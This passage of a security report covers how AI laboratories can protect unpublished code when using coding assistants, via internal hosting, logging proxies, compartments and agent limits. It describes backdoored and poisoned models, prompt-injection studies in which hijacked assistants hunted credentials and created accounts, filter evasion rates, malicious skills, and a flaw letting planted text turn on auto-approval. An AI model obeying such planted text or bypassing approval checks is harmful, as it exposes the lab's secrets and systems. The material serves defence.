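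They suggest several ways to reduce the output. The enclave can remove the reasoning from its replies, combine results and send only a summary, or run data-heavy jobs inside so that their output never crosses the boundary. The protected model can also write a high-level plan for a weaker model outside to carry out. In the running example, the protected model would read the failing test and explain what is wrong with the schedule. A smaller model on the research network would then edit the file and rerun the test until it passed. If this moved 90% of requests to the smaller model, the protected model's replies would fall to 40 MB a day.

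Stripping the reasoning makes the agent harder to supervise, because a researcher who wonders why it deleted a file can't see what led up to the command. The laboratory could keep the reasoning in a log inside the enclave, where a few authorised people could read it.

Like any volume limit, the cap can't protect the thirty lines. It also leaves the model's outputs exposed. Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the assets worth stealing, because an adversary could train another model to imitate them. On the research network, outputs would accumulate in clients' transcripts at 400 MB a day, with weaker protection than the weights have. The cap also doesn't protect copies of the weights outside the enclave. If a laboratory sells access to the same model, the machines that serve customers hold the weights too and produce far more output.

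### How far open-weight models trail on coding

A laboratory with a leading model of its own gives up little by hosting it. Any other laboratory needs to know how much worse an open-weight assistant is than the best closed one, and simple coding tests are a poor guide. In CodeRefinery's guide, which uses figures from 2025, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder scored 88.4 percent on HumanEval, against 87.1 percent for GPT-4. HumanEval tests only short, self-contained Python functions, so a model that runs on a laptop could match a famous closed model on it and still be very poor at finding a bug across forty files. The guide recommends cloud models when quality is critical or the codebase is very large.

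Revolut is better evidence because its engineers use GLM for daily work. In the New York talk, Abitbol told CzechCrunch's audience that the newest closed models are "fantastic". The bank keeps a small budget for using them on the hardest problems, a clear sign that GLM still lags behind them. Even so, GLM is good enough to be the default for 2,000 people.

Revolut's productivity figures don't show that GLM writes better code than Claude, because the bank introduced GLM without the spending limit it had put on Claude Code. According to Xataka, Gemini cut coding time by about 20 percent, and Claude Code added little because engineers used up their monthly budgets of $300 each before the month ended. With GLM, coding time fell by about 60 percent, and the time from picking up a task to having it ready to deploy fell by about 70 percent. AI Engineer notes that the comparison does not separate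 the change of model from other causes. With unlimited tokens, engineers also used the assistant to search internal documents and handle tickets, tasks that Abitbol thinks took up much of their time. The results do suggest that a somewhat weaker model that people can use all day may help them more than a stronger one that they have to ration.

This matters for a laboratory choosing between an internal model and an outside provider, because strict arrangements with outside providers also tend to lead to rationing. But Revolut's engineers can still use a closed model when GLM fails, which a developer working on sensitive insights at RAND's ISL4 is not allowed to do. An AI laboratory's hardest problems are likely to be in the code that contains those insights.

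A laboratory can measure the gap between the closed and open-weight models on its own work. It could take 100 bugs that its engineers have already fixed, restore the code to its state before each fix, and have both models attempt the repair through the same client. An attempt would succeed if it passed the tests that came with the real fix. The bugs would have to come from low-sensitivity repositories, because testing the closed model means sending code outside the laboratory. With 100 tasks, a difference of less than about ten percentage points could easily be chance. The laboratory should also run the open-weight model at the precision it intends to use, since compressing the weights to four bits can lower quality.

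The comparison needs repeating because new weights appear often. Revolut moved from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.3 within months. Spheron reports that GLM-5.3, released on 28 August, is the same size as GLM-5.2 and improved entirely through further training, so a company already hosting GLM-5.2 needed no new machines. But the licence changed from the permissive MIT licence to a custom one. A laboratory that wants to train on the assistant's output should check each new licence for restrictions before upgrading.

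Nobody can withdraw a model that is already on the laboratory's servers, an advantage that coding tests do not measure. In June, according to Digitalic, a US government decision suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and customers who depended on them had to stop.

### Tampered weights

Abitbol responds to worries about using a Chinese model by saying that Revolut downloads the weights and sends nothing back to China. That addresses confidentiality, but the remaining worry is that somebody trained the model to write subtly bad code, and the laboratory can't inspect how Z.ai trained it. Z.ai has been on an American trade restriction list since January 2025 over alleged links to the Chinese military.

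Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. For a coding assistant, the most important kind of subversion is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. They imagine an agent that writes exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American codebase. The bugs are subtle errors in login checks or memory handling, rare enough to look like ordinary mistakes. The trigger could also be a single unusual variable name that an insider plants in the target's repository, or a combination of signs that the model's developer would never test by chance.

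That scenario is invented, and the evidence behind it is more modest. They describe a real case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and could then bypass the safety guardrails of its R1 model. They also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Because the number of documents needed did not grow with model size, they infer that a small number might poison a model of any size. This is an extrapolation, since a trillion-parameter assistant is about 80 times larger than the largest model tested.

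Banerjee and Aarne propose four kinds of defence, and a laboratory that downloads a finished model can use only some of them. Securing the training infrastructure and auditing the training data are up to the developer. The laboratory can test the model for suspicious behaviour and examine its weights, though it would have to guess at the trigger. It can also use what they call AI control, which means assuming that the model might be compromised and checking what it does in use. Scanning the assistant's code for vulnerabilities is a simple version of this, and works equally well against vulnerabilities introduced by mistake.

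Triggers tied to a particular victim are a little easier to look for. The laboratory could give the assistant the same tasks twice, once with the laboratory's real project names and once with neutral ones, and compare how many vulnerabilities the code contains. A clear difference would be alarming, but finding none would prove little, since the trigger could be something else.

Tampering can also happen after the developer releases the weights. People often publish converted or compressed copies of popular models, and a four-bit version from an unknown account may not match the original. CodeRefinery advises downloading only from trusted sources. The laboratory can go further by compressing the developer's official files itself. A matching hash proves only that the files are the ones the developer released.

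None of this makes an outside model safer, because its developer could have been attacked in the same way and the customer can't examine its weights. On a network with no outside connection, the main remaining danger is that a tampered model writes a flaw into the training code. How far it could get depends mostly on how the laboratory confines the agent.

### Leaks between compartments

Moving the model inside keeps code from outsiders but not from colleagues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting insights, because it reduces how many places hold an insight and how many people know all of it. An internal assistant weakens compartmentalisation if its index covers every repository, as in Dr Chen's case, and the person who receives a suggestion may not realise where it came from.

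The index is only one route. The others depend on what the system keeps between requests.

| Where the other team's code sits | How it reaches the wrong person | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| A search index of all repositories | The assistant retrieves passages under its own permissions | Search with the user's permissions, or build a separate index for each compartment |
| The model's weights, after further training on internal code | The model reproduces a technique in a suggestion | Leave restricted code out of the training data, or train a separate copy for each compartment |
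| Server logs and saved conversations | Support staff or a shared folder expose them | Separate logs with the same access list as the code |
| The cache of processed text | In principle, a faster response shows that somebody has already sent the same text | Keep a separate cache for each compartment |

The weights are the hardest of these to repair. An administrator can quickly delete an index entry or restrict a log, but no permission check can trace part of a trained model to the repository it came from. If a laboratory trains its assistant on restricted code, it should treat the resulting weights as restricted, even if the base model was open-weight.

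A model that has had no further training on internal code retains nothing between requests, so several compartments can share its weights as long as they don't share indexes, caches or logs. This is the cheapest arrangement, and it probably suits a laboratory at ISL2 or ISL3. Such a laboratory can often do without an index, because an agent can search files through the researcher's own account, which limits it to what the researcher may read.

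At ISL4, where RAND wants compartments to share as few services as possible, each compartment would need its own servers. This may add little cost when compartments are large. Ten compartments of 20 researchers each would need at least ten eight-chip servers to hold a trillion-parameter model, and the whole staff would need eight to twelve even if everyone shared them. Small compartments would cost more per researcher. A team of three working on the most sensitive technique would need its own server with 1.5 TB of accelerator memory, or would have to accept a smaller model that fits on one or two chips.

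## Sending requests to an outside provider through a logging proxy

A laboratory that lacks a good internal model, or wants the best closed model for its less sensitive code, can let researchers' clients call an outside provider through a proxy. It first needs a provider that will sell to it. This is harder for an AI laboratory than for a bank, because most companies with a strong coding model also compete with the laboratory.

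### Terms that exclude competitors

OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to use its models' output to develop AI models that compete with its products, with an exception. In OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), the exception included models that mainly classify or organise data.

Anthropic's clause is broader. Its commercial terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, bar customers from accessing the services to build a competing product or service, including to train competing models. Anthropic can approve exceptions. It uses the same wording in its terms for schools.

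Read literally, both clauses cover much more than training on a rival's answers. If Codex rewrites a laboratory's learning-rate schedule, the new code is output, and the laboratory then uses that output to train a model that may compete with OpenAI's. Anthropic's clause depends on the purpose of the access, so a researcher could arguably breach it without keeping anything the model wrote.

Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using personal accounts to develop competing products, including any machine learning model. A researcher who switches to a personal plan because the laboratory's access has ended may therefore breach their own contract with Anthropic as well as the laboratory's rules.

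### Access that a provider withdraws

Anthropic has enforced its clause against other laboratories. It revoked OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025, shortly before the release of GPT-5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*, which relays a report in Wired. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* adds that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI replied that it used the access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements, as Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy*.

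Anthropic and OpenAI may have been describing different uses of the same account. The American Bazaar reports that Anthropic offered to let OpenAI keep its access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A laboratory's permission to test a rival's model therefore does not necessarily allow its programmers to write code with it.

In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* quotes a memo in which co-founder Tony Wu told them that, according to Cursor, this was "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors". xAI lost access even though it bought Claude through another company's editor. Wu expected "a hit on productivity" but thought it would push xAI to build its own coding products, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic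 cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*.

WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) describes an unproven allegation that xAI later continued using Claude's outputs to train its own coding models, possibly through personal accounts and another coding service. A laboratory facing such an accusation would be in a better position if it had logged its requests and blocked every other route to the provider.

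OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models to Cursor in 2026, but did not do so. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed ending supply on 12 November and withholding future models in the meantime. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to follow OpenAI's terms, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days.

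Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended the access on 12 November without setting a new end date. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, now called Grok Build, and adds Astra, its most capable model. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, but the companies have published no details. The dispute left Cursor's customers, who had no part in it, with three months of uncertainty.

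Providers can cut off access with much less notice. The State of AI, a small news site, reports that Anthropic gave the coding company Windsurf less than five days in June 2025, when OpenAI was interested in buying it. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to competition. In June 2026, a US government order suspended Anthropic's newest models three days after their public release, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. Anthropic's commercial terms allow it to suspend a service without liability, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

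A laboratory that trains models should ask for written approval that names coding assistants, and should find out what happens if its ownership changes. It should also keep a second provider or an internal model ready. A proxy makes switching easier because the researchers' clients call the laboratory's own address, and an administrator can change the destination behind it. The replacement may behave differently with the same tools and instructions, so the laboratory should test it on real tasks in advance.

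### One request, step by step

Suppose the laboratory keeps its thirty unpublished lines in a restricted repository and has approved an outside assistant for a separate repository of plotting scripts. The researcher starts an agent in the plotting repository and asks it to fix a chart. Each request then goes through six steps.

1. The client sends the request to the proxy, whose address an administrator has set in the client. The researcher has already signed in with their usual work account, and the client holds a temporary credential that works only at the proxy.
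2. The proxy checks that this person may use an outside assistant, that the machine is in a permitted zone, and that the repository is on the cleared list.
3. The proxy scans the text for passwords, access keys and markers of restricted files. It refuses the request, or replaces the offending text with a placeholder.
4. The proxy discards the temporary credential and adds the laboratory's provider key, which neither the client nor the researcher ever holds.
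5. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the provider and forwards the request.
6. The proxy records the request and the reply, then returns the reply to the client.

The client repeats the sequence for every step the agent takes. The encryption between client and proxy ends at the proxy, which lets the proxy read everything and run the checks.

NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model*, part of a reference design for machines on which agents work, describes most of these elements. Staff sign in through the company's single sign-on, sessions are short, and the network blocks any destination not on an approved list. A credential proxy rewrites the part of each request that carries the key. In NVIDIA's NemoClaw software, the agent sees only a local address, `inference.local`, and the gateway behind it adds the real key as the request leaves. NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to give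 an AI coding agent access* argues that even something stolen from the agent's sandbox could not reach the provider directly, because the provider's public address is not on the default list. NVIDIA develops this software, and both documents describe a design without reporting any attempt to break it.

### Whose account receives the text

A firewall rule that permits traffic to a provider's address permits traffic to every customer account at that provider. The laboratory's account, a researcher's personal account and an attacker's account all use the same address, and only the key inside the encrypted request distinguishes them. An attacker could plant an instruction in a downloaded file that gives the agent the attacker's own key and tells it to upload a file to the provider. The firewall would allow the upload as an ordinary connection to an approved company, and the attacker could then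 collect the file from their own account.

To stop an attacker from using their own key to send data to their own account at the provider, the laboratory has to block connections to the provider's address from every machine except the proxy, and the proxy has to replace the key in each request with the laboratory's own. A request that carries the attacker's key then either fails at login or reaches the provider under the laboratory's account. The proxy must also ignore any field that lets a client name a different account or destination. Claude on Amazon Bedrock has the same problem, because other Amazon customers use the same address.

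Some products make it easy to use a different API key. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, notes that developers could have kept OpenAI's models in Cursor after the cutoff by supplying their own API keys. Doing so would have sent their code through accounts outside their employer's contract. A copy of OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to buy, sell or transfer keys, which gives OpenAI grounds to act afterwards but doesn't stop an upload.

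Chat pages are harder to control, because researchers sign in through a browser and no key passes through the proxy. The simplest rule is to block these pages on the research network. If the laboratory wants to allow its own business account, it needs a web filter that decrypts the traffic and a provider that will refuse logins from other accounts on request. Several large online services can refuse logins this way, and a laboratory should ask its provider about it before signing a contract.

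Account restriction protects against an outside thief better than any other control in the proxy. When it works, text that passes through the proxy ends up only in the laboratory's own account, so a thief would also have to break into the provider or that account. It does not protect against the provider, which still receives all of that text.

### Checking the repository

The proxy can easily identify who sent a request and from which machine. It is harder to tell which repository the text came from, because a request is long and may quote any file the agent has read.

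The client could send the repository's name with each request, but a researcher or a planted instruction could change it. File paths in the request text help a little, but an agent started in the plotting repository can still read a notebook in the researcher's home directory that contains a pasted copy of the thirty lines. The request would then pass the repository check, and the lines would reach the provider.

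Tying the credential to a workspace (a virtual machine or container that holds only cleared repositories) is more reliable. NVIDIA gives the workspace an identity separate from the user's and keeps a record for each engagement that defines the agent's task, scope, tools and duration. The proxy then only has to check the workspace's identity. That check is only as reliable as the limits on what the agent can read in the workspace.

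NVIDIA also wants companies to publish a data classification policy before they turn on autonomous agents. A proxy can't enforce rules based on data classifications if the data hasn't been classified. If half the repositories have no label, the laboratory must either refuse all of the unlabeled ones, which will annoy people, or allow them all, which defeats the check.

### Models, features and volume

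Providers now set different retention terms for their strongest models, so a list of allowed models lets the laboratory decide which terms apply. The proxy should refuse requests for any model not on the list. Otherwise a researcher who picks a new model from the client's menu could send code under terms that nobody has checked.

The proxy also needs a list of allowed features, because some aren't covered by zero data retention and others can send text beyond the provider. If the provider's servers fetch web pages or query outside tool servers for the model, stolen text could leave from the provider's network, where the laboratory's firewall has no effect. Providers add features often, so forwarding only approved request fields is safer than blocking a list of dangerous ones.

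A volume cap limits how much each person can send in a day. A heavy user in the earlier estimate sends about 200 MB, so a laboratory might set the cap at 600 MB. One stolen account would then need about four and a half years to send a one-terabyte checkpoint, but 200 stolen accounts would need just over eight days, so the laboratory also wants a cap on the daily total across all accounts.

A proxy can enforce a tighter limit than an ordinary network monitor because it can read the conversation. Only about 5 percent of the text in the 30-request session was new, and the proxy can identify the rest by comparing each item with those it has already forwarded in that session. The heavy user sends a little over 10 MB of new text a day. A daily cap of 30 MB of new text per account would leave room for unusual days, and one account would need about 90 years to send the checkpoint. All 200 accounts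 together would still need more than five months, which is within the year that RAND expects a well-resourced state operation to spend.

A cap can also interrupt legitimate work. An agent might use up the day's allowance by reading one large log file, so the proxy's error message should show the researcher why the request was blocked and include a quick way to ask for a larger allowance.

### What a scan can and can't find

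Scanning works well on text with a fixed form. Many access keys begin with a known prefix, have a fixed length and use a limited range of characters, so a short pattern matches nearly all of them. Passwords that people choose themselves are harder to detect, because `plot_blue_7` could be a password or a variable name.

A laboratory can put a distinctive string, or marker, in every restricted file and have the proxy refuse any request that contains it. But agents often read only part of a file. If the marker is in the first line and the agent opens lines 200 to 230, the request contains restricted material without the marker. Repeating the marker beside each sensitive function helps, although anyone who copies the function into a notebook may leave the marker out.

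The proxy can also check requests directly against the laboratory's restricted code, by storing fingerprints of short sequences of lines from that code and looking for them in outgoing text. This catches pasted code even if it carries no marker. It probably also catches a copy with a few edits, if the sequences are short enough and the comparison ignores spacing and variable names, but it misses code that has been thoroughly rewritten.

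None of these methods detects a secret described in plain English. If the secret in the thirty lines is to raise the step size whenever the loss on a separate set of examples stops falling, a researcher could write that in one sentence while asking for help with a chart. The sentence would share no line, name or marker with the code. An agent might do the same without anyone intending it, for example by summarising a design document it had read. The proxy would receive only ordinary English about training models, which most of the laboratory's requests contain.

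Another model could check each request and judge whether it reveals a secret. The checker would need to know the secrets, so the laboratory would have to gather its best techniques in one place for it to consult. At 400,000 requests a day, a checker that wrongly flagged one request in a thousand would raise 400 false alarms daily, more than a small team could read carefully. Checking only the new text in each request would reduce the number of false alarms and avoid a new one each time the client resends the same file. Such a checker may be worth running on requests from a few teams that do sensitive work, but a laboratory shouldn't approve a repository for use with the outside provider just because the checker exists.

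Redaction means replacing the sensitive text and sending the rest. It suits access keys, because a model rarely needs the real key to fix the code around it. The proxy should use the same placeholder for a given key every time, since a change near the start of the conversation prevents the provider from reusing earlier results and makes each request slower and more expensive. It also has to restore the key when a reply repeats the placeholder, or the agent will write the placeholder into the file and break the program. Redaction doesn't suit an unpublished technique. If a researcher asks why the thirty lines that implement it fail, and the proxy removes those lines, the model has nothing to work on.

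### The proxy as a target

A logging proxy keeps the provider keys and the text of every request on one server, which makes it an attractive target. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source proxy for model APIs, had two serious security problems in the spring of 2026.

On 24 March, an attacker published two altered versions of the LiteLLM package on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used in its release process. The altered versions looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and the contents of environment variables, where programs often store provider keys. They encrypted what they found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address the project does not own.

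Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to removal, and counts more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits that count better, because at the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 downloads even if every one fetched a bad version. Many downloads come from automated systems, so the number of organisations affected must be smaller than the download count.

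Companies running the official LiteLLM container image avoided the malicious program because the image fixes the exact version of each component. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of installations took the latest version. It recommends lock files, which record the fingerprint of each approved package, and a delay, for example three days, before installing anything new. A proxy only needs to reach its providers, the login service and the log store, so a firewall that blocked everything else would also have stopped the malicious program from sending the keys to an unfamiliar address.

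In April, LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed a flaw in the code the proxy uses to check a caller's key. An attacker without a valid key could send a specially written login header and, in some conditions, reach the database behind the proxy (Dholakia and Jaffer, *Security Update*). ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) reports that attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within about 36 hours of its appearance in a public vulnerability database, and that they targeted the tables that hold provider credentials and the keys the proxy issues to its users. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

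Protecting against one of these problems could leave a laboratory exposed to the other. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or move to a later release it had verified. The April flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a laboratory that had settled on 1.82.6 and stopped updating was exposed. A three-day delay is also longer than the 36 hours attackers needed, and PyPI recommends that security fixes skip the delay. A laboratory running a proxy needs someone who reads the maintainers' notices every day and can install a fix within hours.

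The flaw was most dangerous for proxies that outsiders could reach. A proxy on a research network is less exposed, but an intruder who has taken over a researcher's machine can still reach it, as can an agent that follows a planted instruction. The laboratory should therefore treat the research network as untrusted when it configures the proxy.

An intruder in the proxy could steal keys and insert commands into replies, and those commands would then run on any researcher's machine that uses the proxy. Penligent, a security company, notes that whoever controls the gateway may also see prompts and replies. A laboratory can reduce the damage by running the proxy on its own servers, with few administrators and no account that can reach the weight enclave.

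NVIDIA says the reference design's credential proxy can be hosted away from the machine where the agent works, so an attacker who gains full control of that machine's operating system does not get the keys. Administrators can also stop the machine remotely and cancel the user's login. Until they do, the attacker can still send requests as that user, which is one reason for the caps and the log.

### The log as a second copy of the secrets

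A log of every request would hold nearly everything researchers showed the assistant. In the running example, it would grow by 40 GB a day, or by about 2 GB if the proxy stored each piece of text only once. If a laboratory negotiates zero data retention with its provider but keeps full requests for years, it creates the kind of store it asked the provider not to keep.

Without a log, though, the laboratory can't tell what it sent to its provider if someone breaks into the provider's systems. That uncertainty led IronCore Labs to keep outside agents away from its private code.

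Fingerprints help with both problems. The proxy can use a secret key to compute a short code from each line of a request, then store the code with the user's name and the time. After a break-in, the security team computes the codes for the thirty lines and searches for them. If they appear on 3 and 4 March, the laboratory knows when the technique left and through whose session. Nobody can read the lines from the codes, and without the secret key a thief can't test guesses against them. With eight-byte codes and 40-byte lines, the log would take about a fifth of the space of the distinct text. The search finds exact copies but not paraphrases. If the proxy removes spaces before computing the codes, the search also finds copies that differ only in spacing.

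The table gives one reasonable arrangement. The periods are judgements, based on how long RAND expects state operations to last.

| What the proxy records | Who may read it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| User, time, model, repository and size of each request | Security team | Two years or more |
| Fingerprints of the lines sent | Security team, with a key that a second person holds | Two years or more |
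| Full text of requests that the proxy refused or flagged | Security team, with someone cleared for that code | Until they close the case |
| Full text of all other requests and replies | Two people together, for a stated reason | 30 days, or not at all |

As with an internal model's logs, access to the full text should match access to the code, so each compartment needs its own log with its own encryption key. Staff who run the proxy can check that it works using the sizes, times and error codes.

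The laboratory should also send each entry, as soon as the proxy writes it, to a separate machine where the proxy can add entries but not change them. Otherwise an intruder who breaks into the proxy can delete the evidence. The laboratory should never store the logged text in the same database as the provider keys, because a flaw like the one in April could expose both.

Short retention makes it harder to investigate a theft that is discovered late. If discovery takes six months, the full text will be gone and only the fingerprints will remain. A laboratory with a small, very sensitive team might keep that team's text for longer in an isolated store. A court can also order the laboratory to preserve or hand over what it holds, as courts have ordered providers to do.

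### Staff privacy

A full-text log also records how named people work, including their abandoned ideas and embarrassing mistakes. It contains the questions they ask assistants about things other than code, such as how to word a complaint about a manager or explain an absence for medical treatment.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers on its Team and Enterprise plans to inform users that their employer can access and control what they submit. OpenAI's agreement makes the customer responsible for obtaining any user consent that administrators' activities require. These terms cover the providers' products, and a laboratory that records requests in its own proxy must also follow local law. In the European Union, a log that names employees is personal data, so the employer needs a lawful reason to keep it and can't freely reuse it for other purposes.

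Researchers would worry most about the log being reused for performance review. A count of requests per person is easy to produce, and a manager might take it for a measure of effort. If researchers believe this happens, some will move their questions to a phone, where the laboratory has no log. The rule should allow only the security team to search the log by name, require a recorded reason for each search, and limit managers to figures for groups large enough to hide individuals.

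A researcher might also use the assistant to draft a report to a regulator or the board about the laboratory's conduct. If the people it criticizes can read the log, they can find out who is preparing the report. To reduce this risk, the laboratory can require someone outside the management line, such as a privacy officer, to approve any search of the log by name, and can record each search where the security team can't erase it. It should also tell staff plainly to write such reports outside monitored tools.

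## Limiting what an agent can do on a researcher's machine

When a reply arrives, the client uses the researcher's permissions to carry out the actions the model requested. Neither a proxy nor an internal model controls this step.

Those permissions are usually much wider than the task needs. To fix the failing learning-rate test, the agent has to read one repository, edit one file and run Python. The researcher's account might hold all of the following.

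| What the account holds | Why the researcher has it | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the home directory and on shared drives | Notes, notebooks, old branches | Read unpublished techniques unrelated to the task |
| Stored credentials, such as SSH keys and cloud tokens | To log in without typing a password | Log in to other machines, or push code to an outside repository |
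| Access to a checkpoint folder | To evaluate last week's training run | Copy, alter or delete the weights |
| The right to submit cluster jobs | To train and test models | Start a job on a machine that can read the weights |
| Network connections | To install packages and read documentation | Upload a file |

Laboratories can easily overlook the permission to submit jobs. Even if a laboratory keeps every checkpoint off its workstations, an agent with this permission can still reach them, because its jobs run with the researcher's permissions on a machine that has the checkpoints.

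An agent might misuse its access because an attacker planted text for it to read, an add-on or update is malicious, a setting disabled a safeguard, or the model chose a method nobody wanted.

### Text that carries instructions

Prompt injection works because everything reaches the model as one stream of text, and role labels don't reliably stop the model from following an instruction it finds in a file. An attacker can put an instruction wherever the agent is likely to read it. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the instruction need not contain code. A neutral sentence that presents a harmful step as part of the project's routine can be enough.

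The AIShellJack test measured how often instructions planted in a file of coding rules can hijack an AI coding assistant. The researchers placed a poisoned rules file in five real codebases, gave Cursor or GitHub Copilot an ordinary programming task, and recorded the commands it ran. Across 314 planted instructions, success rates ranged from 41 to 84 percent. The hijacked assistants searched for cloud credentials and SSH keys, created user accounts, and scheduled programs to keep running afterward. One assistant, told to find credentials, began searching the whole disk, found that too slow, and narrowed its search to the home directory. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know how a laboratory arranges its machines.

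AIShellJack tested 2025 versions of both products, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) found a much weaker effect in a more recent experiment, *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*. They gave current agents 36 tasks in C and C++, with and without planted project guidance files that presented removing safety checks as good engineering. With the planted files, the share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. In 30 of 204 pairs of results, only one result was secure, and in 15 of those pairs it was the one written without the planted file.

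Santos de Moura and colleagues measured whether the agents wrote weaker code, not whether they would steal credentials or run an attacker's program, so their result does not show that current agents resist planted commands. They also ran each task only once per condition, so they could have missed a moderate effect. A laboratory can reasonably conclude that persuading a current agent to write subtly bad code is harder than the 2025 figures might suggest, but it still has to assume that some planted commands will run.

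AI laboratories are also exposed through their training data, since researchers ask agents to write scripts that process text from the web. Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, simulated such an attack with a small file of social media posts, one of which contained the attacker's instructions. When a user asked an assistant for a program to analyse the posts, the assistant added a function that would fetch commands from the attacker's server and run them. It presented the function as a way to get more data. The attacker did not need to know what program the user wanted or what language it would be written in.

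Filters that look for planted instructions catch careless attacks but can miss most of those written to evade them. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews 78 studies, including an evaluation of six such filters. The filters' developers had reported that at most 3 to 12 percent of attacks got through. When attackers adapted their text to the filter, 78 to 93 percent got through. Maloyan and Namiot ran no tests themselves, and their counts of attack techniques differ between the abstract and the body, so the figures they take from the original evaluation are more reliable than their own totals.

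Even a good filter fails against an attacker who can try repeatedly. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7, an older model, blocked 88 percent of injection attempts in the company's own tests. If an agent read ten planted instructions, each with an independent 12 percent chance of working, at least one would work about 72 percent of the time. Limiting what an agent can do with untrusted text looks more promising. Maloyan and Namiot cite one such design, CaMeL, which gives a provable guarantee on 77 percent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

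### Add-ons and updates

Researchers extend their assistants with skills (folders of instructions for a particular kind of task), editor extensions and tool servers. A skill can be harmful without containing a program, because the agent follows its written instructions. Liu and colleagues note that publishing a skill on a public registry requires only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review or signature to show who wrote it.

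In early 2026, the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public registries and found critical security problems, including credential theft and hidden backdoors, in 13.4 percent of them. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91 percent combined planted instructions with conventional malware. These figures don't account for how often each skill is used, and popular skills may be safer than average. But a researcher who searches for "run evaluation on cluster" is likely to find an obscure one.

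Tool servers add a further risk because the model reads each tool's description to decide how to use it. An attacker can hide an instruction there, where the researcher is unlikely to look, and it may change how the agent uses other tools. A server's owner can also replace a harmless description with a harmful one after the researcher has approved the tool. Maloyan and Namiot report that in a benchmark of 17 kinds of attack on such systems, more than 85 percent worked against at least one product. The rate for any single product would be lower.

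AI coding assistants differ considerably in how vulnerable they are to prompt injection. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, rate seven clients from published reports and add their own tests. They rate Claude Code as low to medium risk, Cursor and Continue as medium to high, and Cline as high. They gave better ratings to clients that kept the user's instructions separate from tool output, asked a person before running commands, and limited how many steps the agent could take in a row on its own. These criteria will probably stay useful longer than the ratings, since the products change every few weeks.

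A compromised update reaches even researchers who never chose to install an add-on. The altered LiteLLM packages of March 2026 reached anyone who automatically took the newest version. A coding client is at least as attractive to attackers, because it already has permission to run commands on the machines of people who write training code.

### Unsafe settings

Many of a client's safeguards depend on settings in ordinary files. If the agent can edit those files, so can an attacker who controls what the agent reads. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let planted text make the assistant turn on automatic approval in the editor's settings, so that its commands ran without the user's approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn that setting on.

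Some settings take effect before the researcher has made any decision. In one version of Claude Code, a poisoned configuration file in a project could run code before the client asked whether the developer trusted the project. Liu and colleagues list related flaws in Codex, Cursor and the Zed editor. Opening an unfamiliar repository can therefore be risky, and researchers often do so when they download code that accompanies other people's papers. A laboratory can have researchers first open such code in a temporary virtual machine with no credentials.

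Liu and colleagues report these as individual flaws, so there is no rate to compare with AIShellJack's. Researchers may well cause problems more often by loosening the settings themselves, since automatic approval is a supported feature and saves time on every task that goes well.

### Actions nobody asked for

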